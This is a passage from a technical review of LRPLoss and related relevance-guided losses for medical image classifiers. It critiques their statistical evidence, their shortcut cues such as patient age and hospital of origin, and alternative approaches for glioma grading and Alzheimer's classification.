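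The rise in focus is weaker evidence than it looks, because LRPLoss trains the network to raise the tumour relevance score used to measure it. A higher score shows that the optimisation worked, but showing that the network now depends more on the tumour would require a separate measurement, such as the change in the predicted grade when someone alters the healthy tissue.

### How much seven points can mean

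The accuracies are hard to judge because the study doesn't give the size of the test set or its mix of grades. If the test set had the same mix as the 336 patients, the baseline of always answering "HGG" would score 77%, and only the network with $k = 1$ would beat it. The baseline would be lower if the slices were balanced. Banerjee and colleagues took four slices from each HGG patient and ten from each LGG patient. With these patients, that would give 1,040 HGG slices and 760 LGG slices, for a baseline of 58%.

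If Šefčík and Benešová held out a fifth of the patients, or 67 people, an accuracy of 0.72 with plain cross-entropy would mean 48 correct grades, and 0.79 with LRPLoss would mean 53, a gain of five patients. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 60% to 81% for plain cross-entropy and 68% to 87% for LRPLoss.

Those intervals overlap a lot, but a paired test is a better way to compare two networks tested on the same patients. It uses only the patients on whom the networks disagree. In the most favourable case, LRPLoss fixed five of the other network's errors and introduced none. An exact test then gives a p-value of 0.06. If it fixed seven errors but introduced two, the net gain is still five, but the p-value is 0.18.

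Counting slices instead of patients would make the sample look larger than it is, because slices of one tumour are far from independent. If slices from one patient are in both the training and test sets, information can also leak between them, and the network can do well by recognising the patient. The study does not report splitting the data by patient. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, measured the effect of such overlap in a popular public collection of brain tumour images, where 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. Six networks scored 94.5% to 95.6% on the full test set and 90.3% to 91.7% on the images free of duplicates and shared patients. The glioma study's accuracy of 0.72 doesn't suggest severe leakage, but leakage could still have affected the four losses to different degrees.

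Training also adds randomness. A network starts from random weights and sees its images in random order, so two runs with the same loss function can differ by several points. The table in Experiment 1 appears to be based on one run per loss function.

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier explanation loss, *GradMask*, over repeated runs. They trained networks to tell images with a lesion from healthy ones, and penalised input gradients outside the lesion. The version they tested uses the gradient of the difference between the two outputs, reasoning that a feature that moves both outputs equally does no harm. They ran 20 random seeds on each of four datasets, with only 64 to 128 training samples, and measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The last column below gives each change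 in AUC divided by its standard error, treating the runs as independent.

| Dataset | Mean AUC without GradMask | Mean AUC with GradMask | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.809 ± 0.042 | 0.836 ± 0.017 | +0.027 | +2.7 |
| Pancreas tumour | 0.776 ± 0.019 | 0.783 ± 0.018 | +0.007 | +1.2 |
| Heart | 0.864 ± 0.032 | 0.877 ± 0.031 | +0.013 | +1.3 |
| Brain tumour (BraTS) | 0.826 ± 0.026 | 0.798 ± 0.019 | −0.028 | −3.9 |

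Simpson and colleagues summarise the results as a gain of 1 to 4%, but that describes only the first three rows. On brain tumours the penalty made the networks worse, and this is the clearest of the four effects. The researchers mention that shrinking the images may have removed so much detail from small tumours that some examples became impossible, which would be a particular problem for a loss that directs the network to the tumour.

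GradMask uses a different explanation from LRPLoss, for a different task, so its failure on BraTS doesn't predict how LRPLoss would do. The spread between seeds is more directly useful. With standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.019, someone who ran each loss only once would have found GradMask ahead on BraTS about one time in five, even though it was worse on average.

### Experiment 2: another group's network

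The second experiment used one of three networks that Banerjee and colleagues had built: one for small patches, one for whole slices and one for slices in three planes. Šefčík and Benešová don't say which they chose, but they describe a slice-based method and cite an accuracy of 0.86, which matches SliceNet, the whole-slice network.

SliceNet closely resembles their own network, but Banerjee and colleagues gave it all four sequences, including post-contrast T1. It has four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and each patient's grade was decided by a majority vote over slices. In a test that left out one patient at a time, it graded 257 of 285 patients correctly, or 90%. Its 86% result came from training on two collections in The Cancer Imaging Archive and testing on BraTS 2017. BraTS contains scans from those same collections, so some patients may have been in both the training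 and test sets, although Banerjee and colleagues call BraTS an independent test set.

Šefčík and Benešová trained this network for 20 iterations with conventional loss and, separately, for 20 with LRPLoss at $k = 1$, and recorded accuracy and the tumour relevance score on validation images. Accuracy rose sooner with LRPLoss, but the two networks ended at similar levels. The relevance score with LRPLoss declined late in training but was still higher on average. Šefčík and Benešová conclude that LRPLoss helps the network find the relevant features faster.

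The seven-point gain from Experiment 1 did not carry over, even with the setting that had produced it. I would expect this if the gain was partly luck, or if any change is more likely to help when the baseline is weak.

Bigger training steps may also explain the faster start, if Šefčík and Benešová kept the optimiser that Banerjee and colleagues used to train SliceNet rather than switching to Adam. That optimiser was stochastic gradient descent, whose steps grow in proportion to the loss, so dividing the loss by a low score acts like a higher learning rate. The effect shrinks as the score rises, much like schedules that lower the learning rate during training. Training with plain cross-entropy at several learning rates would show whether any of them matches the early lead.

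Counting iterations also overstates LRPLoss's speed, because each of its iterations includes an extra LRP pass. A lead of a few iterations may disappear when training is measured in computing time.

It is also unclear whether 20 iterations were enough. Banerjee and colleagues trained SliceNet for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and report that their networks levelled off only after the 50th. If an iteration here means an epoch, Experiment 2 stopped less than halfway to that point. The score was still higher than with conventional training but had been falling, so a longer run might have erased the difference.

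### The claim of robustness

Šefčík and Benešová present the method as a way to correct a network's decisions and argue that letting experts prioritise features makes networks more robust and easier to understand. The idea is sensible, since a network that relies on the tumour should be less affected by changes in the scanner, the hospital or the healthy anatomy. Their heatmaps do look better. LRPLoss gathers more of the relevance in the tumour, while plain cross-entropy leaves it scattered throughout the brain. A doctor would probably find the LRPLoss maps easier to follow.

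The experiments did not test robustness. Both used only BraTS, and neither changed the background to see whether the predicted grade changed. An external test would have been the most direct check, and results on familiar data are a poor substitute. The six networks that Asare compared had accuracies within about one percentage point of each other on the original test set, but their accuracies ranged from 77.6% to 95.0% on 1,675 deduplicated images from another collection. A seven-point difference on BraTS is therefore weak evidence of which network would do better at a new hospital.

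Glioma grading can be tested externally with public data. The 2026 paper *Customized SAM-Med3D with multi-view adapter and T2-FLAIR mismatch features* describes a system trained on scans from the University of California, San Francisco, and tested on 143 cases from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Its AUC for grading was 80.33%. Running the four networks from Experiment 1 on the San Francisco scans would be a comparable test of LRPLoss if the preprocessing matched.

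### Later work on brain tumours

No one, including its inventors, appears to have published a replication of LRPLoss. A search of brain tumour studies from 2024 to 2026 found no other classifier trained with a penalty on its LRP, Grad-CAM or gradient maps. Researchers did use explanations in training during those years, but at other points in the process.

The most similar work in its use of tumour masks is *SegGuidedNet* (2026), a network that outlines tumours. Its loss includes a term that compares internal attention maps with the expert masks for each part of the tumour. This term has a weight of only 0.1 so that it doesn't dominate the main task. Such a term is much easier to use in outlining than in grading, because the main loss in outlining already rewards the network for finding the tumour. A grading label doesn't indicate where the tumour is, so the two parts of the loss can conflict.

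*Explainable deep learning framework for brain tumor detection* (2025) trains a network, produces explanation masks with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and then runs a second round of training on a dataset enhanced with those masks. LIME perturbs parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the input features. Accuracy rose from 97.20% to 99.40% on BraTS 2019 and from 96.80% to 99.80% on BR35H.

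These results are impressive, but they don't establish that training on relevance maps improves glioma grading. As in the few-shot method of Sun and colleagues, the masks come from the network's own explanations, so they could reinforce a shortcut. A second round of training may also raise accuracy by itself. Detecting a tumour is easier than grading one, as the 97% starting point suggests.

In *Efficient and Explainable MRI Brain Tumor Classification via Adaptive GAN-Based Data Augmentation*, Mahadevan, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to make synthetic scans of the rarer tumour types, using scores from explanation methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM as part of its training objective. Across four public datasets, the F1 score for the rare classes improved by 19.7% over the baseline. The classifiers trained on these images included simple methods such as support vector machines,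 which reached accuracies of up to 0.902. The design does not penalise a classifier for using healthy tissue, and more balanced data would probably help the rare classes even without the explanation scores.

Some recent grading networks seem to focus on the tumour without any such penalty. *Segmentation-Free Preoperative 3D MRI Classification of Low-Grade Versus High-Grade Glioma*, also from 2026, describes a network trained on whole three-dimensional scans with no tumour masks. Grad-CAM maps made after training showed activity mainly in tumour-related regions and, in low-grade cases, around the swelling. This evidence is visual and comes from a handful of published examples. The maps were taken from the second-to-last convolutional layer because the last layer's maps were too coarse.

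Asare measured localisation in networks that sort images by tumour type and found much worse results. With the best combination of network and explanation method, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in 25.5% of the 165 test images with expert masks. For many combinations the figure was below 10%, although all six networks had accuracies around 95%. The tumours covered 1.6% of the image on average, so 25.5% is still far above chance. The room for a relevance loss to improve focus evidently varies a great deal with the network, the task and the heatmap, and the 22% to 26% that Šefčík and Benešová started from may not be typical of grading networks today.

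## Whether the tumour region is the right target

Rewarding relevance inside the tumour mask makes sense only if the evidence for the grade lies there, and most of it seems to. *Automatic brain tumor grading from MRI data using convolutional neural networks* (Pereira, Meier et al., 2018) lists the usual MRI signs of a high-grade glioma as enhancing tissue, a dead core, swelling, non-enhancing tumour and mass effect (the pressure a growing tumour puts on its surroundings). A BraTS mask covers the first four, but mass effect appears largely in healthy tissue, for example as squeezed ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces deep in the brain).

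### Evidence outside the mask

Pereira and colleagues trained one network on whole brains and found that its heatmaps often highlighted the ventricles. They suggest that it had learned to treat mass effect as a sign of malignancy. The network graded one high-grade tumour as low-grade, and that tumour had disturbed the ventricles less than one it graded correctly. If this explanation is right, LRPLoss would have penalised the network for using a sign that radiologists also use.

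The evidence for this is thin, though. Much of it comes from guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU. Its maps don't show which grade a region supports. They may also highlight the ventricles because these have sharp edges in every patient, since the same method highlighted the outer border of the brain in an earlier version of the network.

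High-grade gliomas also invade the tissue around them, but a mask needs a definite edge. Bakas, Akbari and colleagues (2017) describe in *Advancing The Cancer Genome Atlas glioma MRI collections with expert segmentation labels* how they outlined the tumours in the Cancer Genome Atlas scans that went into BraTS. A program drew each outline, three people corrected its obvious mistakes, and a neuroradiologist reviewed the result. They left small ambiguous areas as the program had drawn them. The original and corrected outlines of the whole tumour typically shared 96% of the area that either covered, so the program largely determined where the tumour's edge was drawn.

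LRPLoss penalises relevance one millimetre outside the tumour mask as much as relevance on the far side of the brain. Some researchers look for evidence of grade in the tissue just outside the tumour, as the title of *MRI-based intratumoral and peritumoral radiomics for preoperative prediction of glioma grade* indicates. Widening the mask by a few millimetres would be an easy remedy.

The mask also treats all tumour tissue as equally informative, although dead tissue points to a high grade and non-enhancing tumour occurs in both grades. A loss that favoured dead tissue would need the 2015 edition of BraTS, which still labelled dead tissue and non-enhancing tumour separately, according to *Brain Tumor Segmentation with Special Emphasis on the Non-Enhancing Brain Tumor Compartment* (2026).

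### Age

Older people often have bright patches on FLAIR in the white matter around the ventricles. These patches usually reflect ageing or disease of the small blood vessels, so Bakas and colleagues removed them from the swelling label in their masks unless they joined up with the swelling around the tumour.

The patches could still help a network predict the grade, because patients with high-grade gliomas tend to be older. In the 213-patient study of tissue inside and around the tumour, patients with low-grade and high-grade tumours had mean ages of 45 and 56 at one hospital and 44 and 56 at the other. *Beyond invasive biopsies* reports a wider gap, 33 versus 50. In a group of only 51 patients, *High-order radiomics features based on T2 FLAIR MRI* found that adding age to the image measurements raised the AUC for grading from 0.888 to 0.929. A network given the whole brain might get some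 of that benefit by estimating age from the white matter or the size of the ventricles.

BraTS probably has a similar age gap. *Interpreting deep learning models for glioma survival classification* gives a mean age of 62 for 147 BraTS 2020 patients, but doesn't separate the grades. Bakas and colleagues published patient ages for the Cancer Genome Atlas scans, so anyone could check for the gap in that part of the data.

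Age doesn't quite fit the definition of a shortcut, because the age gap was almost identical at the two hospitals and a network that relied on age could pass an external test. But doctors already know the patient's age, and such a network would tend to underestimate aggressive tumours in young people. The mask is therefore useful in discouraging the network from reading age off healthy tissue. However, the ventricles may reflect both age and mass effect, and a mask that excludes them discourages the network from using either signal there.

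### Hospitals

The hospital a scan came from is a more worrying cue. Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien (2024), in *Federated brain tumor segmentation*, examined the 1,251 labelled scans of BraTS 2021 by institution. Four of the 23 institutions contributed only low-grade cases, two contributed both grades, and most of the others contributed only high-grade cases. The grade was known for only about 30% of patients, and most of the scans added in 2021 had no grade. Among the scans that researchers can use for grading, the grade can therefore often be inferred from the hospital. This resembles the COVID-19 X-ray mixtures much more than one would expect from a dataset with so many contributors.

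The Cancer Genome Atlas collections show how much a network could gain from recognising the hospital. In Bakas and colleagues' list, 128 of the 262 glioblastoma patients came from five hospitals that supplied no low-grade cases, and 100 of the 199 low-grade patients came from two hospitals that supplied no glioblastomas. Three hospitals supplied both. Guessing each hospital's more common grade would be right for 79% of the patients, compared with 57% for always guessing glioblastoma. BraTS uses only some of these patients and adds others, so its figures will differ. *Unsupervised learning for vascular heterogeneity assessment of glioblastoma* (2020) reports that 88 of the 210 high-grade cases in BraTS 2017 came from a single centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

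A network can exploit any of this only if it can identify the hospital from the image, which is plausible given the variety of scanners and protocols.

### Shortcuts inside the tumour

A tumour mask does little to stop a network from inferring the grade from the scanner, because the scanner affects brightness, noise and sharpness throughout the image. The network could identify the scanner from the tumour's texture and still get a perfect tumour relevance score. LRPLoss might even train a network that had been identifying the scanner from healthy tissue to identify it from the tumour instead.

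Preprocessing removes only some of these differences. Manthe and colleagues rescaled each sequence of each scan to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which evens out overall brightness and contrast but not noise or blur. Resampling every scan to one cubic millimetre doesn't restore detail to a scan taken in thick slices. Bakas and colleagues chose not to correct the uneven brightness caused by the scanner's magnetic field, because the correction wiped out the FLAIR signal.

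One test for the problem is to train a network to identify the hospital from tumour pixels alone. If it succeeded, a high tumour relevance score would be weak evidence that a grading network avoids shortcuts. Grading patients from a single hospital that supplied both grades would be a cleaner test, but BraTS has few such hospitals.

### Cropping to the tumour

If the tumour is the right target, there are simpler ways to direct a network to it. Pereira and colleagues tried the most obvious one, grading only the part of the scan that contains the tumour. They divided the 285 patients in BraTS 2017 into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and trained two three-dimensional networks of the same design on all four sequences. One network received the whole brain, and the other received a box around the tumour with a margin of 10 voxels on each side. The box came from the expert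 outlines during training and from a separate segmentation network afterwards.

They ran the comparison twice because their heatmaps showed a preprocessing mistake. In the first run, they standardised pixel values over the whole image, which made the black surroundings negative and created a sharp edge around the brain. The networks appeared to use that edge for grading. In the second run, they standardised values within the brain only. The test set had 57 patients, so the reported accuracies convert to the following counts.

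| Input | Pixel values standardised over | Correct grades | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | Whole image | 51 | 0.886 |
| Tumour box | Whole image | 50 | 0.884 |
| Whole brain | Brain only | 51 | 0.891 |
| Tumour box | Brain only | 53 | 0.984 |

With the better preprocessing, cropping led to two more patients being classified correctly, which could easily be luck. The AUC is stronger evidence that cropping helps. The whole-brain network wrongly ranked about 68 of the test set's 630 possible pairs of one high-grade and one low-grade patient, while the cropped network wrongly ranked 10.

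Still, the advantage appeared only after the preprocessing changed, and the explanation for that is not entirely convincing. A false edge around the brain should hurt the whole-brain network's performance most, yet that network hardly improved when the edge was gone. Some of the advantage may be run-to-run variation.

Cropping also shows the tumour in finer detail, because both networks received a block of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels. That could improve grading even if healthy tissue did no harm. But enlarging every box to the same size hides how big the tumour was, which could make grading harder because low-grade tumours tend to be smaller.

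### Segmenting first and learning both tasks

A box still contains some healthy tissue. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *CSF-Glioma*, had their network outline the tumour, set every pixel outside the outline to zero, and grade what was left. They used the slice with the largest tumour area from each of the 335 patients in BraTS 2019, so their data resemble those of the LRPLoss study but also include post-contrast T1.

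In training, the network first learned to outline the tumour. It then learned outlining and grading together, with a loss that averaged the losses for the two tasks. Finally, a penalty on the size of the outline shrank it towards the part of the tumour that the network needed for the grade.

The finished network graded 61 of 67 test patients correctly (91.0%), with an AUC of 96.1%. Zheng and colleagues also trained six ordinary networks on the same slices. The one with the best AUC (95.8%) graded 58 patients correctly, and another graded 59 correctly. The difference between AUCs of 96.1% and 95.8% was not statistically significant. Removing the background therefore did no visible harm, but it is hard to say that it helped.

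When they removed the segmentation module, the AUC fell to 82.7%, which they attribute to the network relying on irrelevant regions. But the ordinary networks were also given the background, and five of the six had AUCs of 89% or more. The low figure probably has more to do with how the rest of their design works without its central part than with the background.

Zheng and colleagues call their method causal because the grade can depend only on pixels inside the outline. This is a much stronger property than a good heatmap, but the size or shape of the outline could still pass information from the background to the grader, because the network uses the whole slice to draw the outline and the grading loss influences the outline during training.

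Learning both tasks together, as in the second stage, can also be used on its own. One set of early layers feeds two branches, one for outlining and one for grading, without erasing anything. The outlining task forces the shared layers to represent the tumour, but the grading branch can still use a shortcut elsewhere in the image instead of that representation. Zheng and colleagues found that replacing their three stages with cross-entropy alone lowered the AUC to 90.2%, but that change removed the shrinking stage as well as the joint one.

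Multi-task networks are common in glioma research. *MRI-based classification of IDH mutation and 1p/19q codeletion status of gliomas* (2022) used one to predict genetic type, with data from 13 institutions. *Glioma Multimodal MRI Analysis System for Tumor Layered Diagnosis* (2025) drew on 1,810 patients, 789 of them with a known grade. It also used tumour outlines to blend tumour tissue from low-grade and glioblastoma cases, and labelled each blend by its proportions, for example 60% low-grade. Because the label depends on the tumour tissue, these images should weaken any link between the background and the grade.

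### Classifiers that produce their own heatmap

GP-UNet and its relatives need no tumour outlines, even in training. In *Weakly-supervised segmentation using inherently-explainable classification models*, Chatterjee, Yassin and colleagues (2022) adapted networks designed to output images so that they output a class. The figures below match those in the 2026 journal version.

The network turns a slice into a stack of feature maps at full resolution. It takes the highest value in each map and combines these values with a set of weights to get the class scores. To make a heatmap, it skips the step that takes the maximum and applies the same weights at every pixel. Writing $F_c$ for feature map $c$ and $w_{kc}$ for its weight in class $k$, and leaving out the bias, the score and the heatmap are

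$$s_k = \sum_c w_{kc}\,\max_{x,y} F_c(x,y), \qquad H_k(x,y) = \sum_c w_{kc}\,F_c(x,y)$$

Only the peak of each feature map affects the score, while the heatmap shows every pixel, so Chatterjee and colleagues are nearly right that the heatmap directly drives the decision. A heatmap can fill the whole tumour even when the score came from a few points. Each value in a feature map also depends on a sizeable area of the scan, so a peak inside the tumour may partly reflect tissue outside it.

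They tested the networks on slices from 346 BraTS 2020 patients, with three classes, low-grade, high-grade and tumour-free. GP-UNet had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.95 for two ordinary networks and 0.97 for MProtoNet, which classifies a scan by comparing it with learned prototypes. They then turned the heatmaps into outlines and compared these with the expert masks using the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. GP-UNet's median Dice score was 0.728 on the slices it classified correctly and 0.669 on all slices, while MProtoNet's was 0.121 on correctly classified slices.

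That is impressive for a network trained without tumour outlines. The tumour-free slices may explain it, because a network can't separate them from the others without finding the tumour. On a second dataset, where every slice contained a tumour and the task was to name its type, the best median Dice score was only 0.10, even though the same network had an F1 score of 0.95. If this explanation is right, tumour-free slices are an easy way to train a grading network to focus on the tumour, but LRPLoss in its present form can't use them.

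The highest accuracy that Chatterjee and colleagues report, 98.7%, is for a larger related network called GP-ShuffleUNet and covers only slices that contain tumour. Always answering "high-grade" would score 79% on those slices. They don't say whether they kept all the slices from each patient on the same side of the split. Their test may also have been easy, because MProtoNet scored 97.8% on it, while they list 86.8% as the accuracy its developers had reported on BraTS.

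### What a relevance loss adds

A relevance loss needs tumour outlines only during training, so a bad outline can't hide part of a new patient's tumour from the grader, as it can in a system that crops images to the outline. The LRPLoss study chose its slices by tumour area, however, so a person or program would still have to find the right slice in a clinic. Joint training and GP-UNet also need no outline at prediction time, but they don't penalise a grader for using the background.

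A relevance loss also differs from cropping in that it encourages the network to use the tumour without removing the rest of the image. Šefčík and Benešová wanted this softer approach, and they also recommend their method for images where the useful areas are scattered. Even at their strongest setting, about a third of the relevance in high-grade images stayed outside the tumour. A network trained this way could still use mass effect if it helped enough. But it could also still pick up the patient's age or the hospital from healthy tissue, which a network that receives only tumour pixels can't do.

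The LRPLoss study did not test which of these matters more for gliomas. Šefčík and Benešová compared their loss only with plain cross-entropy. They did not train a network on cropped or masked slices, or train one to outline and grade tumours together. A network trained on their slices with the background erased would have shown how well the tumour alone predicts the grade. If it had scored no higher than their ordinary network's 72%, there would have been little reason to expect better focus on the tumour to raise accuracy.

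The reverse experiment, training a network on slices with the tumour erased, would be just as useful. It would show how well grade can be predicted from the rest of the brain, provided that the erased patch had the same size and shape in every patient. If the network graded well, the next step would be to compare patients of similar age from the same hospital. Any remaining accuracy would probably come from mass effect or invisible tumour spread, in which case the mask would be too narrow.

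## Relevance losses in other medical classifiers

LRPLoss was one of several losses built on LRP within a few years, and others were tested more fully on patient data. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues, December 2019) introduced one for telling breast cancer from ovarian cancer. The few-shot method of Sun and colleagues followed in 2020 and LRPLoss in 2021. Graz+, a method for recognising Alzheimer's disease, appeared as a conference abstract in 2021 and as a full study in 2022. The journal paper on ISNet, the classifier that Bassi and colleagues train on LRP maps, came out in 2024. The cancer and Alzheimer's researchers both worked with real patient data and did not know in advance which shortcuts, if any, their networks would learn.

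### Graz+

In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022), Tinauer, Heber and colleagues tested Graz+ on T1 scans from a single scanner, 264 from 128 people with probable Alzheimer's disease and 378 from 290 healthy people of similar age.

In ordinary networks trained on these scans, most of the relevance was in the scalp and skull. The usual precaution is skull stripping, in which a program erases everything outside the brain. But this creates a sharp artificial edge, and in networks trained on stripped scans, the relevance was concentrated in the tissue along that edge.

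Graz+ leaves the skull in the image and uses the loss to discourage the network from relying on it. At every training step, the z-plus rule produces a relevance map, and the loss subtracts the relevance inside a mask of the whole brain from the cross-entropy:

$$L = C - \sum_i R_i M_i$$

$R_i$ is the relevance of voxel $i$, and the mask $M_i$ is 1 inside the brain and 0 elsewhere. A standard program generates the mask, so no expert has to outline anything. The mask is much less specific than a tumour outline because it doesn't mark where in the brain the disease shows.

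The map starts from the network's softmax output. If it starts from the probability $p$ of the true class, conservation makes the relevances of all the voxels add up to $p$. Writing $S$ for the fraction that lies inside the brain, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log p - pS$$

A network can therefore lower the new term by becoming more confident as well as by moving its relevance. If 90% of the relevance is already in the brain, the term falls by 0.27 when $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9. It falls by the same amount if $p$ stays at 0.9 and the share of relevance in the brain rises from 60% to 90%.

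The new term can at most double the push toward confident predictions. Cross-entropy alone pushes the two logits apart with strength $1-p$, and the new term raises this to $(1-p)(1+pS)$. The push on $S$ has strength $p$, so it is strongest on scans the network already classifies confidently. The push in LRPLoss weakens as confidence grows, so Graz+ should be better at moving a network away from a shortcut it has already learned.

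Tinauer and colleagues argue that the total relevance is constant, so any relevance gained inside the brain must be lost outside it. That would be true if the map started from both outputs, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The reward for confidence would then disappear. They describe the starting point only as the output of the softmax layer, which could mean one output or both.

### Nine networks and a simple rival

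Tinauer and colleagues trained three kinds of network: an ordinary one on whole-head scans, an ordinary one on skull-stripped scans, and a Graz+ network on whole-head scans. They trained each kind on scans in their original position, on scans aligned linearly to a standard brain, and on scans warped nonlinearly to match it. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on patients and on healthy people) in percent, with standard deviations.

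| Alignment | Whole head | Skull-stripped | Graz+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.26 ± 2.86 | 77.66 ± 4.39 | 80.66 ± 4.80 |
| Linear | 74.27 ± 3.83 | 79.45 ± 3.34 | 86.19 ± 6.01 |
| Nonlinear | 77.61 ± 4.44 | 82.13 ± 5.08 | 83.50 ± 5.90 |

Graz+ scored highest in every row, but its lead over skull stripping was only 1.4 points with nonlinear alignment and 3.0 points without alignment.

Tinauer and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles. It reached 82.00 ± 4.25%. The best Graz+ network beat this by 4.2 points, but the three Graz+ networks averaged 83.45%, and their average AUC of 0.90 was the same as the logistic regression's. They conclude that convolutional networks are not necessarily more accurate than simple volume measurements.

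Their claim that Graz+ neutralises the effects of preprocessing is harder to accept. Its heatmaps look much the same however the scans were aligned, but its balanced accuracy still varied by 5.5 points between alignments, compared with 4.5 for the skull-stripped networks and 6.4 for the whole-head ones.

Relevance was much more concentrated in the heatmaps of the Graz+ networks. The most relevant tenth of the voxels carried about 75% of it, compared with about 20% in the whole-head networks and 35% in the skull-stripped ones. Most of the relevance in the Graz+ networks lay in deep tissue next to the ventricles, even though the mask covered the entire brain. Tinauer and colleagues suggest that the networks could have detected enlarged ventricles, damaged white matter or iron deposits there, among other things, but they could not separate these possibilities.

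The loss may also favour deep tissue. A feature at the brain's surface depends on voxels on both sides of the mask's edge, so some of its relevance can fall outside the mask, while a deep feature's relevance stays inside. If this matters in practice, Graz+ penalises a network for using cortical shrinkage, a well-known effect of Alzheimer's disease. A relevance loss for glioma grading could penalise use of the tumour's margin in the same way.

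### Problems with the comparison

Tinauer and colleagues had no separate test set. They divided the people into five groups and held out each group in turn, keeping all of a person's scans together. For the ordinary networks, they chose the version with the highest accuracy on the held-out group and reported that accuracy. This makes the figures too high, especially where accuracy fluctuates most during training.

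The selection rule for Graz+ added a requirement that 90% of a network's relevance be inside the brain. This could have lowered Graz+'s accuracy by ruling out more accurate networks. The published Graz+ heatmaps also avoid the skull partly because Tinauer and colleagues selected for that. The rule does not explain why the relevance gathered near the ventricles, so that finding is more informative.

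*Increasing Feature Sparsity in Alzheimer's Disease Classification with Relevance-Guided Deep Learning*, a 2021 abstract by Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, describes its groups as age-matched, but the patients had a mean age of 72.1 and the healthy people 66.7. A network that relied on tissue near the ventricles might therefore have been estimating age. Graz+ reached accuracies of 86%, 87% and 90% on these data, and no other network exceeded 86%.

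For the full study, the group dropped 106 scans of healthy people and 5 of patients, which brought the mean ages to within a year of each other. Graz+ kept its lead, so the age gap cannot fully explain it. But the best alignment for Graz+ changed from nonlinear to linear, which suggests that much of the difference between its three results is noise.

### Later tests by the same group

The group's next study, *Explainable concept mappings of MRI* (Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues, 2024), had proper test sets. It applied Graz+ to R2\* maps, which show an MRI measurement that rises with the amount of iron in grey matter. The group used 226 scans from 117 patients and 226 from 219 healthy people. They split the people into training, validation and test sets in ten different ways and trained from three sets of starting weights on each split, for 30 runs in total. Balanced accuracy averaged 75.64%,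 with a standard deviation of 5.16.

That is more than ten points below the best result of 2022. The stricter testing may not be the reason, because R2\* maps contain different information from T1 scans. The study also included no unguided network for comparison.

*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) supplied that comparison, using the same scans. On R2\* maps, ordinary networks reached an accuracy of 64.2% without skull stripping and 77.0% with it, while Graz+ reached 75.9%. Accuracy was therefore nearly 12 points higher with guidance than without it, but the study found no significant difference between Graz+ and skull stripping. The Graz+ figures for sensitivity and specificity match those of the 2024 study, so these are probably the same runs and not a replication.

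The 2025 study also grouped the heatmaps by similarity. After the heatmaps were warped to a standard brain, only those from Graz+ formed groups that matched the split between patients and healthy people. Networks with almost equal accuracy had evidently learned to use the scans differently.

Skull stripping may be a weaker alternative to relevance losses than it looks. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks on 990 T1 scans of patients and 990 of healthy people from ADNI, a public collection from many hospitals. Accuracy was 71.1% on whole-head scans and 81.6% on skull-stripped ones. They then turned every voxel black or white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter and left mainly shapes. Networks trained on skull-stripped versions of these images still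 reached 78.1% to 81.6%, depending on the brightness threshold.

Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut, in which the network relies on the outline that skull stripping creates. The label is debatable, because the outline also shows how far the brain has shrunk, and shrinkage is a real sign of the disease. Their test on scans from Graz is better evidence of a problem:

| Training and test images | Accuracy on ADNI | Accuracy on Graz scans |
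|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull-stripped | 81.6% | 72.9% |

The advantage of skull stripping almost vanished. Brain volumes after stripping differed systematically between the two sources, which the researchers think may have caused the drop.

A relevance loss that only matches skull stripping on familiar data might therefore outperform it at another hospital. The researchers mention this kind of regularisation as a possible remedy, but they did not train a Graz+ network in the ADNI study, so the idea is untested. *Disease‐driven domain generalization for neuroimaging‐based assessment of Alzheimer's disease* (2024) describes a related method meant to perform well across several groups of patients. It guides the classifier with precomputed saliency maps and was competitive with other methods designed for unfamiliar data. But a model produces those maps, so they could carry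 over its shortcuts.

### Sparse relevance instead of a region

Etmann and colleagues had no region to mark. Their data were mass spectra, which record how many ions an instrument detects at each mass (strictly, each ratio of mass to charge) for one spot on a slice of tissue. They couldn't list every mass that separates breast cancer from ovarian cancer, but they expected only a small part of each spectrum to matter. Their method, deep relevance regularisation, therefore penalises relevance wherever it falls:

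$$L = C + \lambda\left(\sum_i |R_i| + \sum_i R_i^2\right)$$

The sum of absolute values pushes most relevances towards zero. On its own, it would tend to keep one peak from a group of peaks that rise and fall together and discard the others. The sum of squares counteracts this. The relevances were computed with LRP-0.

Etmann and colleagues computed relevance from the logit of the true class rather than its softmax probability, because the gradient of the probability contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero when the network is confident. A penalty based on the probability would therefore weigh most on uncertain spectra. They wanted it to weigh most on confidently classified spectra, reasoning that a network can tolerate tighter restrictions on examples it already classifies well. By that reasoning, LRPLoss penalizes the wrong images.

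This penalty also affects confidence, but in the opposite direction from Graz+. Ignoring bias terms, the relevances add up to the logit, so the sum of their absolute values is at least as large as the logit. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by giving the true class a lower score, without making its relevance sparser.

Two laboratories, in Bremen and Trier, measured the same tissue from 99 patients with breast cancer and 84 with ovarian cancer. Etmann and colleagues trained networks on spectra from one laboratory and tested them on the other laboratory's spectra, using only patients they had left out of training. They chose $\lambda$ with data from the training laboratory alone and then moved it one step higher, expecting that the unfamiliar laboratory would call for a stronger penalty. For comparison, they fitted a linear classifier to a small set of peaks that separated the classes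 well. These are the balanced accuracies:

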